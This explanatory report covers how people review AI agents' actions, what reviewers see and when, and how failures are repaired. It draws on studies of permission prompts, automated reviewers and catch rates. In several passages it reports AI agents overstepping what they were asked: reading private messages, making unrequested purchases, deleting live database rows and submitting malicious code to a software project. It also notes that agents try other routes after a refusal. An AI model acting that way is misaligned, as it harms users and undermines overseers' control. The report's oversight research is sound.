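# Human review of AI agents: who reviews, what they see, when they intervene and how failures are repaired

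## What is a human review boundary for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, for example to search files, run commands, send email or pay out money. A human review boundary is the set of written and enforced rules that specify which of the agent's actions a person decides on, who that person is, what they see, when they can intervene and how the organisation repairs failures.

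Instead of "human review boundary", companies usually use the shorter phrase "human in the loop". Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) reports that the industry used the phrase in three ways. It could mean that people prompt and steer an assistant, that they take over at key moments, or that they check the finished work. Operator, an OpenAI agent that carried out tasks on websites, was an example of the second use because it handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. These are quite different jobs, since someone who types in a password is not judging anything the agent has done.

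### The agent loop

IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no settled definition of an agent. It instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

A language model only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies its inputs. The software runs the tool call, adds the output to the prompt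 and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In an invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model generates a call to look up the order, and the software runs it and returns the price and the delivery record. The model then generates a second call to refund the full price to the customer's card. If the software runs that one too, money leaves the retailer's account, a confirmation goes back to the model, and the model writes a reply to the customer. This agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong, but nobody knows in advance which are wrong. A refund might be wrong because the customer kept goods that should have come back, or because the amount is too high.

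When the retailer's agent proposes a refund, the software around the model, called the harness, can let the call through, refuse it or hold it before it is carried out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the same order, in which the model proposes an action, the harness mediates, and only then does the environment change. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, developers can insert their own code at this point to intercept, modify or block a call. If someone denies a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The refusal stops only that call and the run continues, so if the retailer's agent is refused a cash refund for the kettle, it might propose store credit instead.

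### Where a person can enter

A person can intervene at five points in an agent's run, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature for each.

**Before the task**, a person can write standing rules that allow, block or require approval for a whole class of actions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can allow a trusted command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, so the agent stops asking about it. An organisation can set such rules for all its staff. The retailer might allow every order lookup and block any change to a customer's bank details.

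**At the plan**, the person reads what the agent intends to do. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores a project and proposes changes without editing the source files. The retailer's agent might propose to refund all 60 customers whose parcels were on one lost lorry, and a manager could accept or reject the whole plan. The manager would be approving an intention, and the calls the agent then makes may not match it.

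**Before an action**, a permission prompt holds one tool call until someone allows or denies it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that intercepts the call, pauses, shows a person the proposed action with its context, and resumes according to the decision. Luo and Leon-Garcia call this pause a checkpoint, though in software the word more commonly means a saved state to which a system can return. Not every call needs a prompt. In the research prototype that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, scrolling down a page never does, and a separate language model judges whether a particular button click does.

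**During the run**, a person who is watching can interrupt. A Claude Code user can press a key to cancel the running tool call and halt the agent. The user can also type a correction without stopping anything. The model receives it once the current calls have finished and adjusts before its next step, so a correction can't stop a harmful call that is already running.

**After the result**, the person inspects what the agent did and tries to fix any mistakes. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can return to that copy (a rollback). These checkpoints cover only file changes. Anthropic excludes actions on remote systems such as databases, so a rollback would not reverse a payment made through a remote payment system.

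### In the loop and on the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop", which is older than AI agents, to three fields. In aviation, the human was meant to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses also helped train the system. The user of an AI agent today can have all of these jobs.

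An agent with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision. With a human on the loop, the agent keeps running while a person watches and may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the distinction more precisely by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent or change it.

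In practice this depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the retailer's software holds each refund until a clerk clicks "approve", no refunds go out while the clerk is at lunch. If the software instead pays each refund after half an hour unless the clerk cancels it, every refund that comes due during lunch is paid, including the wrong ones. The two set-ups could look almost identical on screen. An older scale of automation places them next to each other, as levels five and six, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between them. They also hold that a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes.

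People on the loop differ in when they act relative to a decision. Someone who watches live can still change the current decision, someone who reads the logs every week can change only later ones, and someone who writes the standing rules shapes decisions before they are made. These differences don't depend on how much time passes. If the retailer holds refunds all day and releases them at five o'clock after a clerk has looked through the batch, the clerk reviews them hours after the agent proposed them but before any money moves.

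The labels apply to individual decisions, so one person can hold several roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. For braking, the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement for agents, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards. One intermediate level requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A retailer that worked this way would have a human in the loop for large refunds and, at best, a human on the loop for small ones.

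### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

The value of a late intervention depends on whether the action's effects can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes on this basis. An effect is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, as by deleting a newly created empty file. It is compensable if exact restoration is impossible but a further action can offset the effect, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee. It is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state or acceptably offset the effect, as when someone deletes the only copy of the family photographs. The fourth class covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The scheme mirrors the "saga", which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced to database theory in 1987. A saga breaks a long job into steps and pairs each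 step with another that compensates for it if the job fails.

Zhai and colleagues also separate the agent's own record of its work from the state of the world. Software can always cut the record back to an earlier point because it is only data, but deleting the record of a refund doesn't reverse the payment.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. A full record of that state must exist. Whoever is acting must already have the power to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. If an agent overwrites a price on a shop's website, the shop can restore the old price from the version history in seconds, but if a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, the third condition fails.

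How a sent email is classified depends partly on how the categories are defined. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes and counts email as irreversible, since the software cannot restore the earlier state by itself. IMDA also gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, but some of it is about what the emails contain. A correction is enough when a message gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not when it sent a patient's medical file to a stranger, and the agent would have used the same tool for both.

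### The four questions

A company that wants to describe its review boundary, beyond the choice of which actions a person decides, has four questions to answer:

- **Who reviews?** The company names the person or post that decides, and states what that person has the authority to refuse.
- **What do they see?** The company lists the information that reaches the reviewer along with each proposed action.
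- **When can they intervene?** The company identifies the point in the loop at which the reviewer enters, and what the agent does if the reviewer never responds.
- **How do failures recover?** For a wrong action that gets through, the company states who repairs it, by what steps, and what nobody can get back.

Suppose the invented retailer announces that "a human reviews refunds". A customer or an auditor who reads this knows very little.

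The human reviewer could be a clerk in the finance department, a shop manager or a contractor paid by the case. There is almost certainly more than one, because 1,000 refunds at a minute each take 16 hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer may have the power to refuse a refund, or only to flag it for someone else. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the party that delegates a task, the operator who approves actions on that party's behalf, and the people who live with the consequences. With a coding agent, one user often both delegates and approves. In the retailer's case, the company delegates, the reviewer approves and the customer is affected by the decision. A program, instead of a person, may do most of the reviewing. Claude Code has a mode in which an automated reviewer checks most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, and recent versions start in that mode by default in the terminal.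 A retailer with a similar arrangement might still say that a human reviews refunds, meaning only the few that reach a person.

The clerk might see only a name and an amount, or might see the customer's message, the photograph of the kettle, the delivery record and a list of earlier refunds. With only a name and an amount, the clerk can't tell a good refund from one that is wrong because the goods never came back. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post on the use of agents in institutions, addresses this sort of case, in which someone may have the title of reviewer but only a narrow view of what the system did.

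The word "reviews" can describe checks made at almost any time. The clerk might approve each refund before the money moves, cancel refunds within a half-hour window, or read a sample at the end of the month. Approving refunds beforehand gives the clerk a chance to stop all 20 of the day's wrong refunds. A month-end review is too late to stop any of them, and a random sample of 50 would contain, on average, one wrong refund.

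The retailer can recover from a wrong refund by withdrawing it while it is still in a queue, before it takes effect. Once the money has reached the customer, the retailer can ask for it back but may have to write it off. Zhai and colleagues count a settled financial transaction as irreversible. A "reverse" button in the payment system does not prove otherwise, and Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund or delete operation does not by itself show that all the consequences are limited. A tired clerk may also wrongly refuse one of the 980 good refunds, and the rule "a human reviews refunds" does not specify whom the owner of the cracked kettle should write to.

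## Why is an unspecified human reviewer only a hope?

A retailer that tells its auditor "a human reviews refunds" wants the auditor to expect fewer wrong refunds, but the statement alone gives no reason to expect that. A reviewer prevents harm only if several steps all succeed. If the company has not decided who reviews, what they see, when they can intervene and how mistakes get fixed, nobody can say how likely each step is to succeed.

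### A chain of conditions

For a reviewer to stop a wrong refund, the software has to send the refund to review instead of paying it automatically. A person with the authority to refuse has to be available and recognise that something is wrong. The refusal then has to take effect before the money leaves. The chance that all of this happens is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The table shows this calculation for the 20 wrong refunds that the invented retailer's agent proposes each day.

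| What has to happen | Probability, given the steps above | Wrong refunds left in the chain, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends the refund to review | 0.9 | 18 |
| An authorised person is available | 0.95 | 17.1 |
| That person recognises the problem | 0.136 | 2.3 |
| The refusal takes effect in time | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.105, so review prevents about 10% of the harm, and roughly 18 of the 20 wrong refunds still go out. If the retailer then repairs 80% of the harm that got through, for example by recovering money from customers, about 18% of the original harm remains (0.2 × 0.895). That is equivalent to the harm from three or four wrong refunds a day.

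All of these inputs are invented except 0.136, the share of paid testers who refused a dangerous command in a coding study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Refund clerks might do much better or worse.

With these numbers, better staffing and faster software would help little. Even if the retailer made routing, availability and timing perfect, review would prevent only 13.6% of the harm. If it raised recognition to 0.5 and changed nothing else, review would prevent 38%. Repair reduces harm about seven times as much as review in this example, but only because money can often be recovered. If the effects had been irreversible, about 90% of the harm would remain.

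The calculation is simplified. It treats all wrong refunds as equally harmful and ignores the good refunds that a clerk refuses by mistake. It also assumes that a refusal ends the matter, although the agent may try another route. The 80% for repair is probably too high, since someone has to discover a mistake before repairing it, and the mistakes that the clerk missed are likely to be harder to spot. A company also cannot simply measure the four probabilities separately and multiply them, because reviewers may be scarce in the same busy hours in which they hurry. A catch rate from a quiet morning would then be too high for a busy afternoon.

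Still, a retailer that could fill in this table would know far more than one that could say only "a human reviews refunds." That phrase could describe a reviewer who stops nearly everything or one who stops nothing.

Several steps can fail in a single incident. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The alarm system involved no AI, but it depended on people to confirm a fire before anyone called the fire brigade. It sent the monitoring office a short message that there was a fire, without its exact location. The employee on duty was working unsupervised on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. People were involved throughout, but the employee who received the warning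 didn't know enough to act on it, and the procedure was too slow for a fire.

### What an effective overseer needs

The chain shows where review can fail, but not what a person needs to succeed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a philosophical account in which the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. The account sets four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, for a person to be an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

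**Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does a procedure in which others routinely ignore the overseer's decisions. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one. Causal power depends mostly on when reviewers can intervene, and partly on who they are, because a description of the reviewer should include their authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates authority from the ability to intervene. For example, a clerk may have full permission to cancel refunds but no workable way to cancel one that the bank has already settled.

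**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. The overseer needs to understand, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what they can do about it and what would follow. This depends mainly on what reviewers see, but also on who they are, since an experienced clerk may notice things in a delivery record that a new one would miss. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers of AI agents have particularly poor epistemic access. Companies tell users to check the agent's work and prevent harm, but the mechanisms users would need to do this well are almost entirely missing.

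**Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A person can lose it through severe lack of sleep, or through a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues count the uneventful job as a failure of the oversight even if the person is conscientious. The retailer's answer to "who reviews?" therefore has to cover how many refunds the reviewer handles and for how long, as well as a name or job title.

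**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must recruit the best candidates and also watch for unfairness in the software that ranks them. A refund contractor paid by the case has a similar conflict, because careful review costs them money. This condition also concerns who reviews, and it may be the hardest to secure through software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, although more satisfying work could help.

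Someone who lacks any one of these is not an effective overseer, however much they have of the others. But Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they don't say how much is enough in a given setting. A retailer can therefore use their account to decide what to look for in a reviewer, but not to judge whether the reviewer is good enough.

The account also barely covers the fourth question, how failures are repaired. Sterz and colleagues include reversing faulty decisions in their definition of oversight and mention options to "undo" what a system did, but they don't discuss who should repair the damage when an overseer misses something. Even an overseer who meets all four conditions will still miss things. Zhu and Cai want evaluations of oversight to measure how well recovery goes, along with detection, the quality of interventions, the time they take and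 the mental load on the reviewer.

### How much a reviewer can change

Even a reviewer who notices every error can only do what the set-up permits. Chiodo and colleagues classify set-ups by what they permit the reviewer to do, using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is an idealised computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. They treat the human as the outside source. They call a question real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and they don't count stopping with no output as a different output.

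This gives them three main types of set-up:

- In **trivial monitoring**, the machine asks no real questions. The person can let it finish or stop it, but the output, if there is one, is already fixed. In mathematical terms, the machine computes a total function by itself.
- In **endpoint action**, the machine does its work, asks one real question and gives the person's answer as its output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
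- In **involved interaction**, the machine asks more than one real question, possibly with no limit set in advance, and each answer can change what it does next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or ignore a single suggested route is a trivial monitor, while one who chooses among several finished routes performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver might say they want to visit a sibling, answer questions about when and with whom, and end up with advice to take the train.

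A clerk who can only approve or reject a finished refund is doing trivial monitoring. If the amount is too high, the clerk can block the refund but can't correct it. Chiodo and colleagues think people in such passive roles may be especially prone to getting tired, trusting the machine too much and lacking the courage to stop it. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver could take over at any time, but was looking down after 19 minutes with nothing to do and got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

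AI agents don't fit the scheme well. A denied tool call usually doesn't end the run, so the denial can change the final output. Under the definition, a coding session with 50 permission prompts is then an involved interaction, the type in which people have the most influence, even if the user clicks "allow" 50 times without reading. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against mistaking a large amount of interaction for high-quality interaction. The classification is best read as an upper limit on what a reviewer could change, and a court has already considered more than a reviewer's formal power. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, lenders relied heavily on a credit agency's score, and the EU's Court of Justice treated the result as a solely automated decision, although a person at the lender was formally free to decide otherwise.

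### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a human reviewer can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on the oversight of algorithms in government, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of them treat human involvement as what makes an algorithm permissible. But most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably spot an algorithm's errors and override it in the right cases, as these policies require them to. If so, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid pressure to fix or abandon it by pointing to the human reviewer. Responsibility also moves from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

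One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it does change sentences, it has to be accurate, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it accurate.

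An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gives some support to the idea of false comfort, showing that the option to intervene can make a system more attractive without making it safer. In the experiment, 292 people predicted how well school students had done on a maths test, using an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Participants knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. When the estimate counted as their final answer, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it first, this rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their answers. But they were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. The participants were mostly university students who got no feedback on their predictions, so the result may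 not carry over to professional reviewers.

Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues about how far better design could help. Green expects some improvement but sees a deeper problem. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask people to judge those predictions, which is harder than making them. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed, point to studies in which operators did catch a system's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has clarified what it requires. The right answer probably depends on the type of error. When an algorithm predicts that a defendant will be arrested again, nobody can check the forecast at the time, but a clerk with the right record can check whether a kettle came back to the warehouse, even if the clerk is no better than the agent at handling refunds. Green's objection is weaker for that kind of check,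 though it would apply to an agent whose work the reviewer can't follow.

Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Green doesn't want algorithms to run without humans.

### What an ill-defined reviewer still adds

One could object that some review is better than none. In the example above, the reviewer stops two wrong refunds a day. Experiments on repeated inspection also show that a second look can help even when the second person makes less effort. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people searched images for rare targets, one after the other. When the second person could see the first one's marks, they spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. In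 *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people checked circuit boards that a reliable robot had already inspected. They found on average 3.3 of the five defects that the robot had missed, while people who worked without the robot's marks found 4.2 of the same five. All of these participants knew exactly what they were looking for, which a reviewer whose task is unspecified may not, but even a much worse reviewer would catch something.

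The objection is correct as long as the company changes nothing else because of the reviewer. If review prevents 10% of the harm, a small increase in risk can cancel the benefit. Suppose the retailer, reassured by the reviewer, accepts a cheaper agent that proposes 23 wrong refunds a day instead of 20. After review, more than 20 still reach customers, which is worse than the original agent with no review. This is a small example of Green's argument, and whether it applies depends on what the company would have done without a reviewer.

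Engineers who expect someone to review an agent's actions may set it up with more care, but it is at least as plausible that they will take less. Chiodo and colleagues warn of a two-way deferral, in which the designers rely on the human to keep the system safe while the human relies on the machine. The evidence for either effect is thin. Cymek cites a study of materials testing in which inspectors who believed that a second inspection would follow found as many flaws as inspectors who worked alone. There is therefore little reason to expect that a reviewer whose role the engineers couldn't describe will make them more careful.

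Sterz and colleagues regard power, knowledge and self-control as requirements for moral responsibility. On their account, a reviewer who is ineffective because they lack one of these is not morally responsible either, so naming that reviewer cannot be defended as a way to give customers and courts someone to hold to account. A clerk who saw only a name and an amount, and had no way to see more, was not in a position to answer for the refund. People in such positions seem to feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had a choice. A company can still blame the clerk, but doing so would not prevent the next wrong refund.

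### What "hope" means here

Safety engineers distinguish between a person who may well help and a person whose help they can count on. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial sites where an operator must respond to alarms. According to its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a basic-grade alarm can count as reducing a risk by a factor of up to ten, but only if the arrangement includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries the response out. The refund review above reduces harm by a factor of only 1.12. According to slides from the regulator's laboratory, HSE (2016), it would not accept a safety calculation that relies on an operator who has other demands on their time, even though such an operator may still answer the alarm.

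An unspecified human reviewer is only a hope because the company can't claim credit for the reviewer in advance, even though the reviewer may turn out to be excellent. In July 2026, a maintainer of a public software project refused malicious code from an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance was the only safeguard, with no reliable technical barrier in place.

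A company that specifies and measures every detail of its review may still find that the review is weak, but it then has a result to act on rather than a hope. If the review stopped only two of 20 wrong refunds, for example, the company could cap the amount the agent may pay out, or spend more on recovering money. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes such measurements, including the reviewer's catch rate on deliberately planted faults and the time taken to halt the system in a drill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that oversight should be judged by its practical effectiveness, not by the presence of a named reviewer.

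## How often do people catch an agent's harmful action?

Two experiments from August 2026 come closest to measuring how often people catch an agent's harmful actions. In one, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands from a coding agent. In the other, people supervising a simulated personal assistant blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Neither figure is a general catch rate, but the differences between the two set-ups help explain when reviewers do well.

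### Anthropic's experiment

The lower figure comes from a study that Anthropic published when it made an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

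Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

By these counts, adding a person behind the automated reviewer would have helped little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

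Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed about the same throughout.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, but the study's design is a bigger concern. Anthropic tested its own product and used the result to justify switching customers to it. Its article describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, and the company built the automated reviewer to block destructive and irreversible actions, so the test may have favored the software. The article also doesn't report how often the testers or the software stopped harmless commands during the study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

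The testers were not working on their own projects. People may read more carefully when their own files are at risk than when they are paid to finish a task in a test environment, where a dangerous command can't do much damage. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The article also leaves unclear how many of them were software developers, since it calls them "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

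Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect which testers got as far as their fiftieth prompt. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who click through prompts quickly will reach their fiftieth sooner.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live service's database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. A developer may keep manual approval on because the work is dangerous. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions,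 so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

Outside critics have mostly focused on the automated reviewer. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted in response to the announcement that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent stress test of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Neither source gives a reason to think people did better than the experiment suggests, and Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people down.

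The design flaws could change the size of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they would have to be very large to reverse it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice can be consistent with the results, because checking one important change is a different task from answering the fortieth prompt of the afternoon.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

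Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and someone who never reads the requests approves 100%.

More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. The approval rate is then 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*. When bad requests are rare, the catch rate hardly affects the approval rate. The table shows three clerks at the invented retailer, where 20 of the day's 1,000 refunds are wrong and all three clerks approve 97%.

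| Clerk | Wrong refunds refused | Good refunds refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every record, and is a little too strict | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| Checks some records and guesses the rest | 5 | 25 | 25% |
| Refuses 30 refunds at random | 0.6 on average | 29.4 on average | 3% |

A reviewer's approval rate can set an upper limit on the catch rate if the share of bad requests is known. If 10% of requests were bad, a reviewer who refused 3% of all requests could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 1% were bad, the same reviewer could have caught all of them.

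Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, and by August the rate was 97%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

People also refuse agents' actions for reasons other than harm. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions, and takes the difference as evidence that people look harder at plans. They probably do, but a plan also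 contains more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong feature.

People's own accounts and their settings give better evidence of inattention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so care with code did not carry over to actions. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

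Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of them may run the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little damage, which would make turning off the prompts reasonable. For the rest, no human reviews the agent's actions before they happen, so a catch rate measured on people who answer prompts does not apply to them.

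*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone may keep clicking "allow" because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. Software that learned from those clicks to stop asking would automatically allow later actions on the basis of inattentive approvals.

### Yan's experiment with people outside the software industry

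In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and paperwork. Eleven actions were needed to do what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

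Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group of 34 people decided on every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, which let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

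People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. People who set standing rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

The reason is that 114 of the 140 rules participants wrote were "ask", while 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule prompts the participant to decide when the action comes up, so participants still had to decide on most overreach themselves. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about, or 67%. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreach actions they were asked about. The table gives the approval rate for each action.

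| Overreach action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people with an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
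| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Part of this difference is a selection effect. The most cautious people chose "never" for some categories and so received no prompts about them, which left a less cautious group to answer the rest. But selection can't explain all of it, because even counting actions that were automatically blocked or allowed, 60% of all overreach in the standing-rules group went ahead, still well above 40%.

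Yan's data don't explain why people with rules approved more. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, and thought less about the actions that still reached them. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their sense of control didn't reflect how well they were protected. Before the task, Yan asked everyone how an assistant should handle similar cases, and many participants later departed from their answers. In the group with rules, 56 overreach actions reached participants as prompts even though they had answered "never" for such cases, and they approved 24 of them.

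In the group with an automated reviewer, participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and most of the prompts removed were harmless. Seven of the ten actions they saw were overreach, but they blocked only 53.9% of those. The filtering did not make people noticeably better at refusing overreach.

The experiment was short and scripted, and participants risked nothing of their own. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment to make up its numbers, but that group did slightly worse in the original sample alone. The result probably reflects these four broad categories more than standing rules in general. Someone who wants the assistant to buy an airport ride but not a lounge pass can't express that with one rule for all spending. However, the private-information category contained no necessary actions, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" there.

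### Why the two catch rates differ so much

Most of the difference between the two catch rates must come from something other than fatigue during long sessions. Yan's participants, who caught 59.6%, answered at most 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, but Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions.

Part of the difference probably comes from what people read. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions, such as "Read your private messages", that they could judge without technical knowledge, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which can be hard for even a programmer to interpret.

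The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants that their task was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, and every prompt interrupted it.

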